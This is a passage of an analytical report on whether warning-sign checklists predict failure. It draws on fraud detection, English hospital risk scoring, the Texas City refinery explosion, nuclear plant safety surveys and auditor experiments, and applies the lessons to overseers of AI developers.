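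Tests on public data do not support the signs of rationalisation. None of Skousen's stand-ins for rationalisation helped to separate fraudulent companies from honest ones. In *Fraudulent Financial Statement*, a study of 143 companies, Suyanto found that some measures of pressure and opportunity were linked to fraud, but no measures of rationalisation were.

The auditors may still be right. Public documents contain very little about managers' attitudes, and a change of auditor is a poor proxy for what someone could learn by talking to them. In Bell and Carcello's data, which came from auditors who had dealt with the managers, lying, evasiveness and an aggressive attitude were linked to fraud. Skousen also thought that better proxies might be needed. The disagreement could mean that attitude predicts fraud but only people who deal with the managers can see it, or that auditors remember managers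 as shifty once they know about the fraud. The studies can't separate these explanations, because none of them recorded auditors' impressions before the outcome was known.

This is a reason for overseers of AI developers to write down their impressions early. A director who thinks managers brush off safety advice may have noticed something that no public document would reveal. That impression is much stronger evidence if the director wrote it down and dated it before anything went wrong.

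### Revenue growth measured against the industry

Brazel, Jones and Lian (2024) tested the comparisons that auditors make rather than checklist items. Early in an audit, auditors estimate what a figure should be and look for a gap between the estimate and the company's recorded figure. They call the source of the estimate a benchmark. For example, an auditor might estimate this year's revenue from last year's revenue or from revenue growth in the rest of the industry.

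North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that researchers first surveyed 30 auditors about which benchmarks they used. The two most common were the company's figures from the previous year and the relationships between different figures in its accounts. The auditors used four other benchmarks less often, although auditing standards also describe benchmarks such as industry trends.

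Brazel and colleagues then compared 429 frauds that the SEC had documented between 1994 and 2014 with data on public companies that had not committed fraud in those years. They looked for benchmarks that picked out the frauds without also flagging large numbers of honest companies. Neither of the two favourite benchmarks was a good indicator. Their usefulness varied over the two decades, and at times they did not work at all. Industry data, cash flows and non-financial measures all did better. The best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and that of its industry.

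A plausible reason is that managers who falsify accounts control both figures in a comparison between this year and last year, so they can make the trend look smooth. They have much less influence over the revenue of other companies in their industry. The researchers also found that some companies committed fraud when revenue was falling across their industry. These companies were hiding a decline that their competitors were reporting, so their results looked normal compared with the previous year but much too good compared with their competitors' results.

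Skousen had tried a similar measure, sales growth compared with the industry average, and it added nothing to the main formula. But that study had only 86 pairs of companies and dozens of candidate measures, so its finding is weak evidence against a result based on 429 frauds. Even so, the best of the six benchmarks may not be good enough by itself. An honest company with a successful new product will also outgrow its industry, so an auditor still has to find out whether a fast-growing company is honest.

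The finding bears only indirectly on how overseers might judge AI developers. Comparing a new model's testing time with that of earlier models is like comparing a company's accounts with last year's. If a developer cut its testing by a few days with every release, each release would look unremarkable next to the one before. Figures from other developers would help to show the gap, unless all the developers were cutting back together. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute did find loosened safety frameworks at all four of the companies they graded highest. An overseer therefore also needs a fixed starting point, such as the testing time from several releases ago.

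### Frauds that nobody discovered

All of these studies count a company as honest if nobody has caught it. Some of the "honest" companies were probably committing fraud at the time, which Skousen lists among the study's limitations. Regulators often identify a fraud only several years after it happened, so the problem is greatest for recent years.

The effect of undiscovered frauds on the results is hard to predict. If they have the same signs as discovered ones, the measured false-alarm rate is too high, because some of the alarms were correct. If they stayed hidden because their managers avoided the usual signs, the measured detection rate is too high, because the hardest cases are missing from the count. The SEC may also be more likely to investigate companies with conspicuous growth, in which case growth would partly predict which companies get caught.

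A larger sample does not solve the problem of undiscovered fraud. With 429 known frauds, Brazel and colleagues could measure how known frauds differed from other companies more precisely than Skousen could, but they still counted undiscovered frauds among the other companies.

### What a similar test of AI developers would need

People would first have to agree on which outcome to measure for AI developers, whereas fraud researchers could use one that others had already defined. The outcome might be that a developer released a model without a test or safeguard that its safety framework had required at the start of the year, which is easier to count than "safety practice got worse." Fixing the date would keep a later rewrite of the framework from hiding the omission.

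The outcome also has to be judged separately from the signs. If shorter testing is on the checklist and the people judging the releases treat it as proof of decline, the checklist will appear to work perfectly. They should not see the completed checklist before deciding which releases were bad.

Investigators would have to examine the sound cases as closely as the bad ones. A researcher who counted disclosed incidents as bad outcomes would penalize Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI for looking for incidents and reporting them, while classifying a developer with poor monitoring as sound. Undiscovered fraud creates the same problem in studies of companies, and the problem may be worse for AI because no regulator investigates AI developers as the SEC investigates public companies. The sound cases should also come from the same period as the bad ones and involve models of similar capability, so that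 differences between the two groups don't simply reflect how quickly the industry is changing.

The hardest part of testing a checklist on AI companies is that there are so few of them. Six signed the White House accord, and the EU Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover 15 at most. If researchers eventually agreed on ten bad cases and a checklist had flagged seven, the detection rate would be 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 93 percent. The same calculation for Skousen's 86 fraudulent companies gives a range of roughly 54 to 75 percent.

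Researchers could get more cases by counting model launches instead of companies. But launches by one company share managers, habits and deadlines, so the 12 OpenAI launches that David Robinson documented provide much less information than 12 launches by separate companies. A sign that seemed to predict trouble might only be peculiar to OpenAI.

Overseers could still begin collecting the data now. For each release, they would mark every sign as present or absent on a dated form before anyone knew how the release had turned out. The date matters because if OpenAI later had a serious failure, Robinson's resignation would look like an obvious warning, and people would be less likely to remember similar departures at companies where nothing happened. No single auditor will see enough releases to test a checklist, so auditors at different developers would have to use the same form and pool their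 results.

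## Whether indicator lists predict poor safety in hospitals and industrial plants

English hospitals allow a better test of indicator lists than corporate fraud does, because fraud researchers have to treat every company that nobody has caught as honest. From 2013 to 2016, the hospitals' regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), scored them on a list of indicators and then inspected all of them, whatever their scores. Researchers could therefore compare the scores with what inspectors found at both good and bad hospitals.

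### How the CQC turned indicators into a risk band

The CQC oversees more than 30,000 health and social care providers, so it wanted data to show which ones to inspect first. An earlier tool combined hundreds of weighted indicators with hand-coded comments. *Wisdom of patients* notes that the tool was heavily criticized for its complexity and for the quality and timeliness of its data. In 2013, the CQC introduced a much simpler tool, Intelligent Monitoring.

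Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, describe how it worked. The CQC collected about 150 indicators for each trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals. They included death rates, waiting times, staff and patient surveys, whistleblower reports and the uptake of flu vaccine among staff. A trust scored 0 on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk, usually according to how far its figure was from the norm or from a target. The CQC then expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible score:

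R = (sum of the scores) / (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

Suppose 100 indicators apply to a trust, and it scores 1 on six of them, 2 on two and 0 on the rest. Its total is 10 out of a possible 200, so R is 5 percent, which falls in band 3 of six. Band 1, the highest risk, started at 7 percent, which a trust could reach with seven elevated risks, scored 2 each, and 0 on the other 93 indicators. Every indicator had the same weight, so a poor figure for flu vaccination could add as much to the total as a poor figure for deaths.

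### How well the bands predicted inspection ratings

Early results looked good. In the Care Quality Commission's *CQC refreshes its priority bands for inspection*, chief inspector Mike Richards said that band 1 hospitals had tended to deliver poorer care in the first 18 inspections, though Nottingham's hospitals were an exception.

Griffiths and colleagues tested the tool on 103 inspections. In each one, a large team of specialists visited a trust, on average 77 days after its latest score came out, and the CQC rated the trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The researchers used the bands that the formula produced. They left out the CQC's manual moves of trusts it already knew were failing into band 1, which would have made the tool's predictions look more accurate than they were.

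| Trusts flagged | Trusts counted as bad | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 1 to 3 | Requires improvement or Inadequate | 39 of 82 (48%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Band 1 only | Inadequate | 6 of 13 (46%) | 21 of 90 (23%) |

With the first cut-off, the tool flagged good trusts slightly more often than bad ones. With the second, Inadequate trusts were twice as likely as the others to be in band 1, close to the ratio for a change of auditors in the fraud research. But this was the most favourable of several cut-offs the researchers tried, and with only 13 Inadequate trusts, the difference could be due to chance. An inspector who visited only band 1 would also have missed seven of the 13.

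Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. Giving every indicator equal weight may have obscured the useful ones, or trust-wide figures may have hidden poor safety in one department. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or may have measured something different from the indicators.

Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, gave each indicator its own weight. They had first ratings for all 156 trusts, but gaps in the data left 120 trusts and 57 indicators. A formula fitted to all 120 trusts predicted 72 percent of the ratings correctly, but guessing "Requires improvement" for every trust would have been right 62 percent of the time. When the researchers fitted the formula to the first half of the trusts, it predicted every rating in that half correctly but only 24 percent in the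 second half, about what chance would produce.

There were too many measures for so few cases, as with Skousen's longest fraud formula, so the 24 percent reflects the small sample as well as the quality of the indicators. The CQC's own score also failed, and it is a fairer test of the tool because nobody had fitted it to the ratings.

Allen and colleagues also found that the scoring discarded information. On the safety indicators, 94 percent of the scores were "no evidence of risk", yet inspectors later rated most trusts "Requires improvement" for safety. A trust just below the threshold on every indicator looked free of risk, but a trust that crossed it on one indicator did not, even if it was far below on all the others. A checklist marked only present or absent has the same weakness, so an overseer of an AI developer should record the number of testing days as well as whether testing got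 shorter.

The CQC has since replaced Intelligent Monitoring, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. Patient feedback, which doesn't come from hospital managers, may work better. *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that patients could collectively identify poor care.

### Low injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate as a sign of safety, although that rate did not show how well the refinery was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

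BP judged the refinery largely by its rate of personal injuries, most of which come from everyday accidents such as falls. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, known as process safety, requires different precautions. Seat belts and safety harnesses reduce injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken gauge. Explosions are also so rare that a plant can neglect its equipment for years without raising its injury rate much.

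In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Yet releases of hazardous material from equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the share of process safety tasks completed had fallen from 95 percent to 79 percent. Three workers died in accidents in 2004. BP's senior refining executives considered intervening but held back because injury rates had improved, and the reports to BP's board did not mention the refinery's three major accidents. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

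Better information was available. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery and interviewed 112. Their January 2005 report described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Managers accepted the findings, but on 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

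An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker also concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, as quoted by Uchenna Izundu.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry and its main union agree on two kinds of indicator for process safety. Leading indicators show whether people are taking precautions, such as finishing equipment inspections on time. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as near misses. The Chemical Safety Board also recommended that BP's board make sure executives used both.

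The Texas City explosion is enough to show that a seriously dangerous plant can have a good injury rate. It is much weaker evidence that the recommended indicators would have predicted the explosion, because the investigators chose them with hindsight. Some comparisons from before the explosion do support the indicators. Texas City accounted for over 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety failures in early 2004, and it ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available. But the investigators did not count how many refineries had similar figures and never exploded.

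### Safety surveys at nuclear plants

In summer 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total, for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). The survey's 60 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", covered safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that affect how safely people work. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

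Sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns. The correlation was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 the year after, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

The links were real but modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that the worse-scoring half of the sites included about 59 percent of the sites in the top half for shutdowns, compared with 50 percent if sites were picked at random. The overall score had no significant correlation with injury rates in either year, so injuries were a poor guide to other aspects of safety at these plants too.

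Other industries show links of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The average correlations between safety surveys and accidents or injuries ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 in strength. One meta-analysis found a stronger link in studies where the survey came before the accidents.

However, the nuclear study does not show that surveys give early warning of decline. A plant that was badly run in 2010 was probably still badly run in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust for that. None of their 11 measures covered major accidents, which are too rare to analyse.

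Some questions were much more useful than others. Almost all workers strongly agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.5 out of 7, and these answers had little connection with performance. But where workers thought their colleagues did not promptly identify and report problems, the regulator tended to receive more complaints from staff in both years. An AI developer's staff survey should therefore ask what happens to people who raise concerns, as well as whether respondents believe in raising them.

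### How departures from a rule become normal

The tower that overflowed in the fatal start-up at Texas City had been overfilled many times before, though less severely. In more than three-quarters of its start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid rose above the level gauge's range, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records.

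Safety researchers use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard. Someone breaks a rule, perhaps for a good reason, and nothing bad happens. Breaking it again seems less risky, and eventually people treat this as the normal way to do the job. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel, 2007) warned that a long period without an accident can breed complacency, so that "people can forget to be afraid."

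A yearly snapshot can easily miss a change in performance. The refinery's completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. Someone who saw only the 2004 figure might have considered it a modest shortfall from the 90 percent target. Allen and colleagues make the same criticism of Intelligent Monitoring, because one of two hospitals with identical scores could have been improving while the other got worse.

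Frequent measurement also helps separate a trend from an unlucky month. From 2007, a system at Imperial College London checked death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at English hospitals every month. It added up small differences from the expected rate, so that a slight but persistent excess eventually triggered an alert. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by the group behind the alerts, the system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

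But a trend reveals normalisation only while deviations are becoming more common. If operators had overfilled the tower equally often in each of the five years, a graph of overfills would have been flat. To notice the problem, an overseer would have had to compare the start-ups with the written limit rather than with one another.

Accepting unsafe practices is not a precise warning sign either. Convenience Store News quotes the panel's finding that all of BP's US refineries tolerated serious deviations from safe practice. Of the five refineries, only Texas City had a disaster on this scale.

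### What AI developers share with hospitals and plants

AI developers have the commercial pressure of a refinery but little of the outside inspection that made the hospital and nuclear studies possible.

| | English hospitals | US nuclear plants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable sites | 156 trusts | 65 sites | Six signatories to the White House accord |
| Outside inspection | Every trust, between 2013 and 2016 | Regular inspections, with a new assessment of each plant every quarter | No regular programme |
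| Who sets the safety standard | Mainly the regulator | Mainly the regulator | Mainly the developer |

Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study that also had few sites, only 13 offshore oil and gas installations. Its correlations between safety surveys and accidents were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. Trends are also harder to interpret at an AI developer than at a reactor, which changes little from year to year. A new AI model may be much more capable than the last, so the same amount of testing may no longer be enough.

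AI developers may have a measure similar to the injury rate. A company could steadily reduce its models' offensive or mistaken answers, which are frequent and easy to count, while its protection against theft of the models got weaker. A board that receives a safety figure should ask which danger the figure measures.

Like refinery start-ups, model releases happen repeatedly, leave records, and are usually covered by the developer's written rules. An overseer could take the rules in force on a fixed date and count how many releases since then departed from them, including departures that managers approved. If nine of the last 12 releases skipped a required step, the overseer would have found a pattern like the one at Texas City without data from any other company.

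## What happens when an auditor fills in a checklist

Even if every sign on a list is informative, an auditor still has to read about the company, decide which signs are present and turn the ticks into a judgement about fraud. A useful sign can lose its value at any of these steps.

Researchers study the steps in experiments where they write up a company as a short case, ask auditors to rate its risk of fraud, and give only some of them a checklist. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average ratings is the effect of the checklist. Unlike the studies of real frauds, which compared companies, these experiments compare auditors judging the same company.

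### Lower ratings for a fraudulent company

In a 1989 experiment by Pincus, a red-flag questionnaire made auditors less suspicious of a company that was committing fraud. Pincus gave the questionnaire to some auditors and not to others, and used one case with fraud and one without. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (2012), auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower in the fraud case than those who did not, and it made no significant difference to the ratings in the case without fraud. The questionnaire therefore narrowed the gap between the two companies' ratings, although it was meant to widen it.

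Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, reports that auditors with the questionnaire collected information more completely and consistently than those without it. If so, they probably went wrong when they combined it. Pincus suggested that unaided auditors had concentrated on the bad signs, while those with the questionnaire had considered a more even mixture of good, neutral and bad ones. Any long form could have this effect. If a fraudulent company shows five of 25 signs, its auditor ticks "no" 20 times and may feel reassured by the absence of signs that most frauds lack anyway.

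Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to SEC enforcement action. The auditors assessed the company's risk and planned audit tests. Some had a standard checklist arranged under the risk categories of SAS 82, and some had a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made set of tests. The auditors with the checklist again rated the risk lower than those without it, and because the company was fraudulent, their ratings were less accurate.

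However, Asare and Wright did not include a company without fraud in their experiment, so their checklist might have lowered every rating by the same amount. An audit firm could correct for that by lowering the rating at which it investigates. Pincus's experiment is better evidence that a checklist can do harm, because ratings fell significantly only where there was fraud.

Asare and Wright also compared the planned tests with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. Auditors who started from the standard programme planned less effective tests than those who had to write their own. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests either, but they were keener to consult a fraud specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore also make auditors less likely to ask for help.

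### How irrelevant facts dilute a judgement

A company's files are full of facts that have nothing to do with fraud, but in many experiments such facts still affect fraud ratings. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which mixing irrelevant facts with diagnostic ones weakens a judgement.

*A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) describes how Nisbett and colleagues demonstrated the dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to predict things like how much electric shock somebody could tolerate. People who also read irrelevant facts about that person made less extreme predictions.

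Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, looked for the same effect in auditors. Perry describes the procedure:

1. The auditors read about a client as it was before a particular event.
2. They read about the event, which had either raised or lowered the client's exposure to fraud. With it came working papers from later in the year that had no bearing on fraud. These made the client look good, bad or neither.
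3. They stated how much they thought the client's exposure to fraud had changed.
4. In a separate task, they rated the effect of events like these on their own, without the irrelevant papers.
5. Hackenbrack put both sets of answers on the same scale and subtracted the second from the first.

The auditors reported a smaller change when the irrelevant papers were included. Where the risk had risen, papers that made the client look good or bad diluted the judgement more than neutral ones did. If auditors average the evidence, we would expect even irrelevant bad news to make them less worried about fraud. Suppose an auditor scores each fact from 0 to 10, where 5 means that it has no bearing on fraud. A single fact scored 8 gives an average of 8. Adding three irrelevant facts, each scored 5, lowers the average to 5.75, although nothing has contradicted the worrying fact.

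*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) describes the two main explanations of why people do this. One is that people judge by resemblance. An auditor has a mental picture of a fraudulent company, and each fact that isn't in the picture makes the client look less like it. The other is that participants assume an experimenter gave them each fact because it mattered. Under either explanation, dilution could affect directors reading a report to the board, since they may reasonably assume that the writer had a reason for including each item. If only the second explanation is right, dilution might largely disappear outside the laboratory when nobody has selected the evidence.

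Experience seems to help auditors disregard irrelevant facts. *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* (Shelton, 1999) compared how audit seniors, who are a few years into the job, and managers and partners judged whether a company could stay in business. Irrelevant facts diluted the seniors' judgements but did not significantly affect those of the managers and partners. This matters for fraud checklists because a senior commonly completes the form and proposes the first rating, as partners at several large firms told Wood.

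The evidence on accountability is mixed. Hoffman and Patton (1997) told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced colleagues. These auditors gave higher fraud ratings overall but showed just as much dilution. In contrast, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), found that accountability affected how often and how strongly internal auditors showed dilution. Time pressure reduced dilution in a 1997 experiment by Glover, probably because auditors in a hurry concentrated on the facts that mattered. This result gives little reason to hurry audits, since Perry cites several other studies in which time pressure made auditors less effective.

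In Perry's own experiment, with 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, adding irrelevant facts to a case lowered high ratings of the risk of misstatement and raised low ones, an effect called dilution. An overseer whose file contains too much irrelevant material may therefore worry too little about an unsafe company and too much about a safe one. Perry also showed some participants extracts from the PCAOB's standards to remind them how to audit the item in question, but this did not consistently reduce dilution.

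### Wood's test of a checklist with irrelevant facts

Wood suspected that a checklist might worsen dilution, even though it tells auditors which facts to look for. A list of red flags in effect describes a fraudulent company, so it could encourage auditors to judge a client by its resemblance to that description and to count every fact not on the list in the client's favour.

Wood tested this on 140 audit seniors with an average of 38 months of experience, drawn from four of the largest firms. They all read about a small publisher of college textbooks. In the higher-risk version, managers' pay depended on fairly aggressive sales goals, and the four executives on the seven-member board all belonged to the chief executive's family. In the lower-risk version, managers had fixed salaries and six of the seven directors were outsiders.

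Half of the versions also contained six irrelevant facts, such as that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays and that its property taxes had fallen. Nine partners and managers had rated these facts beforehand as having little or no bearing on fraud. Some seniors completed a checklist of 19 risk factors, marking each as present or absent, and the others had no checklist. Every senior then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher than normal). The average ratings were:

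| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk client, with checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Higher-risk client, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |
| Lower-risk client, with checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Lower-risk client, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |

Among seniors with the checklist, the irrelevant facts lowered ratings by an average of 0.63 points. Without the checklist, ratings rose by 0.15, which is close to no change. If the checklist did not affect dilution, a difference this large in the direction Wood predicted would occur about 4 percent of the time. For the lower-risk client alone, the difference was not significant.

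The seniors knew that the extra facts were irrelevant. When Wood asked them afterwards how much each one should affect a fraud rating, their answers averaged close to zero. Recognising that a fact was irrelevant evidently did not stop it from influencing their ratings.

Wood concludes that the checklist impaired the seniors' judgement, but the results in the table are more mixed. When the file held only relevant facts, seniors with the checklist rated the higher-risk client at 7.00, almost a point higher than seniors without it. When the irrelevant facts were added, the two groups' ratings were almost the same, at 6.50 and 6.60. So the checklist did not make the seniors much less suspicious of the higher-risk client.

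The seniors with the checklist also rated the higher-risk and lower-risk clients further apart. Their ratings differed by 1.42 points without irrelevant facts and 1.68 with them, compared with 0.46 and 1.23 for the other group. Wood did not test this difference between the groups, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests it could be due to chance. But Pincus found the opposite, that a questionnaire narrowed the gap between ratings. Wood's experiment is reasonable evidence that irrelevant facts can cancel a checklist's benefit, and weak evidence that auditors would do better without one.

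The seniors without a checklist showed no dilution, which is also surprising because Hackenbrack and others had found it in auditors who had no checklist. Wood's case took less than half an hour to read and rate, while a real audit involves far more documents over several days, so the experiment doesn't show whether dilution would be larger or smaller in a real one.

### Adding up the signs with a formula

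To avoid this problem, Wood suggested having a senior complete the checklist and a more experienced manager decide the rating, or using a formula to calculate the rating from the senior's answers.

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, defend checklists more broadly. They argue that some of the criticism applies only to generic lists whose items one auditor combines by judgement. They think checklists could do better if firms tailored them to the client and the task and if auditors relied on a formal rule to combine the answers.

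Boritz and Timoshenko's description fits the experiments. Asare and Wright used a standard checklist. Wood deliberately included items that did not apply to the client, to imitate a real audit, and the seniors had to turn 19 answers into a rating unaided. But Boritz and Timoshenko's article is a review. Finding out whether a formal rule helps requires comparing auditors who have one with auditors who do not.

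*Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, 1997) had already made that comparison. The researchers divided 93 auditors into four groups and asked them to assess how likely management fraud was in cases with different levels of risk. One group worked unaided, and another had a checklist with no rule for combining the answers. The third had a statistical model that suggested a rating, much like the logistic regression formulas described earlier. The fourth had an expert system, a program that reaches its assessment through a dialogue with the user.

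The expert system's users were the best at telling higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, and they also chose more consistent audit actions afterwards. Auditors with the statistical model came second, ahead of both the checklist group and the unaided group. This supports Boritz and Timoshenko on formal scoring and fits Tseng and Chang's finding that a formula classified real engagements more accurately than auditors did. However, the experiment provides no evidence about tailoring, and the expert system, which produced the best results, is more elaborate than a score.

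Eining and colleagues put the expert system's success down to reliance: its users accepted its advice more readily because they had taken part in reaching it. Auditors often reject advice from a formula. Hayes reviews several experiments on this:

- Boatsman and colleagues (1997) gave 118 auditors a computerised checklist that recommended an audit plan. When the auditors faced penalties for a wrong decision, they tended to move away from its recommendation.
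- Davis (1998) asked 206 auditors whether a company could stay in business. They appeared to ignore a statistical model but made some use of an enhanced checklist, which had a combination rule that they could easily verify.
- Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) gave auditors a formula for deciding how many items of stock to test. The auditors seem to have chosen a number first and then worked backwards to inputs that produced it.

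Hayes then tested 132 audit seniors and found that their reliance on an aid depended more on how useful they thought it was than on factors examined in earlier studies, such as confidence in their own judgement. A simple rule that people understand and use may therefore be worth more than a better formula that they override. People can also rely on an aid too much. In a study that Hayes summarises, students kept relying on a tax worksheet even though it was often wrong.

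A formula has one clear advantage over intuition because a fact with no place in it cannot affect the result. Cancelled holidays, however many, would not have changed a rating calculated from Wood's 19 answers. But the formula also leaves out relevant facts that nobody put on the list.

Some formulas also cause dilution, though. The CQC's risk score for a hospital trust was the trust's total as a percentage of the worst possible total. Adding 50 irrelevant indicators to a list of 100 would have cut the score of a trust that looked normal on the new ones by a third, for instance from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. A score that adds up weighted signs without adjusting for the length of the list avoids this.

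There are no past cases from which to calculate weights for AI developers, but an overseer could set rough weights in advance and apply them the same way each time. Ratings would then be more consistent between people and between years, and it would be obvious when someone departed from the rule, though the weights themselves could still be wrong.

### Tailored lists, group discussion and frequencies

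The benefits of tailoring are less well tested than those of formal scoring. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, 89 auditors each used one of two lists. One followed the fraud triangle, and the other added a fourth heading for whether somebody at the company had the skill to carry out a fraud. Auditors with the longer list gave higher risk ratings. So the contents of a list affect the ratings, but higher ratings are an improvement only if they go to companies with a higher risk of fraud.

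A more promising approach is to make auditors think about what the signs mean. In the experiment reported in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to link each client's red flags to its managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. With this kind of prompt, an auditor who ticks "rapid growth" would also have to ask what managers would gain by exaggerating it.

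Discussion may help as well. Alon and Dwyer (2010), in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, varied whether auditors worked alone or in groups and whether they had a list of fraud risk factors. Groups with the list made better decisions, even though they relied on it less. This suggests that a list may be more useful for a group to discuss than for one person to fill in. Most of the other experiments tested individuals, so their results may not fully apply to audits under SAS 99, which requires the audit team to discuss fraud.

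Experienced auditors may not use a checklist unless they have to. White and Harding, in *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, asked seniors and managers to think aloud while they looked for the significant risks at a client. Most ignored the checklist provided, and a few used it at the end to review their work. The auditors who did best built a mental model of how the business worked and kept searching until nothing in it seemed inconsistent. Using the checklist last may be a sensible compromise, since the auditor forms a view of the company first and then looks for anything missing.

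Eilifsen and colleagues tried a different remedy and reworded the question. They asked some participants how many companies like this one would be fraudulent, rather than the probability that the company was fraudulent, because people often reason better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Participants gave one estimate after reading three facts that were diagnostic of fraud, and a second after reading three more that were not.

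The first experiment analysed responses from 108 graduate auditing students, 70 of whom were practising auditors. When the extra facts were favourable to the client, those who answered with probabilities lowered their estimates by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for those who answered with frequencies. The difference was not significant when the extra facts were neutral or unfavourable.

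That effect is large but less secure than it looks. The researchers had excluded 66 other people who completed the questionnaire, mostly because they did not regard all of the diagnostic facts as signs of fraud. The participants and the expert panel also disagreed about which of the extra facts were irrelevant, so some of the 25-point fall may have come from people who reasonably thought a favourable fact was relevant.

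The second experiment, with 110 students and practising auditors, used facts that were more plainly irrelevant, and the changes in estimates almost vanished. After reading favourable facts, people who answered with probabilities raised their estimates by about 0.9 of a percentage point, and those who answered with frequencies lowered theirs by about 0.5. Eilifsen and colleagues interpret this as less dilution in the frequency group. But dilution would lower the estimates, and the probability group's estimates did not fall. Asking for frequencies takes no extra effort and may help people discount favourable information, but the second experiment gives little reason to depend on it.

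### An AI developer's shortened tests in a reassuring file

The participants in these experiments were auditors, accountants and students judging companies' accounts. Applying the results to overseers of AI developers is an extrapolation, and the following example is invented.

Before the release of a new model, a director on the developer's safety committee receives a file and has to rate how likely the release is to have a serious gap in its safeguards. The director reads that the evaluation team had 11 business days for testing, compared with 25 for the previous model. The director also reads that customer satisfaction has risen, the model translates poetry better than its predecessor, the company has endowed a scholarship, a new office has opened on time, and the safety team has a new logo.

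Suppose that 20 of every 100 releases have such a gap, and that testing gets much shorter before 12 of those 20 and before 16 of the 80 sound releases. Of the 28 releases with shortened testing, 12 have a gap, or 43 percent. Now suppose that customer satisfaction rises before half of all releases, whether or not they have a gap. Among releases with both shortened testing and higher satisfaction, six have a gap and eight don't, so the share is still 43 percent. The poetry, the scholarship, the office and the logo are just as irrelevant, so reading about them should not make a director less worried about the shortened testing.

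If the effect were as large as in Wood's experiment, a rating of 7.0 on the ten-point scale would drop to about 6.4. That drop would seldom matter to a committee that discusses every release in detail, but it could matter a great deal to one that investigates only releases rated 7 or above.

Some reassuring facts deserve weight. If the file recorded that the developer had automated half of its tests, and the evaluation team confirmed that the same tests now took 11 days, the director should worry less about the shorter period. To tell such facts from padding, the director can ask whether each would be less likely to appear if the developer were cutting corners. A company with inadequate testing can endow a scholarship as easily as any other, but it would find it harder to produce records showing that it finished every planned test.

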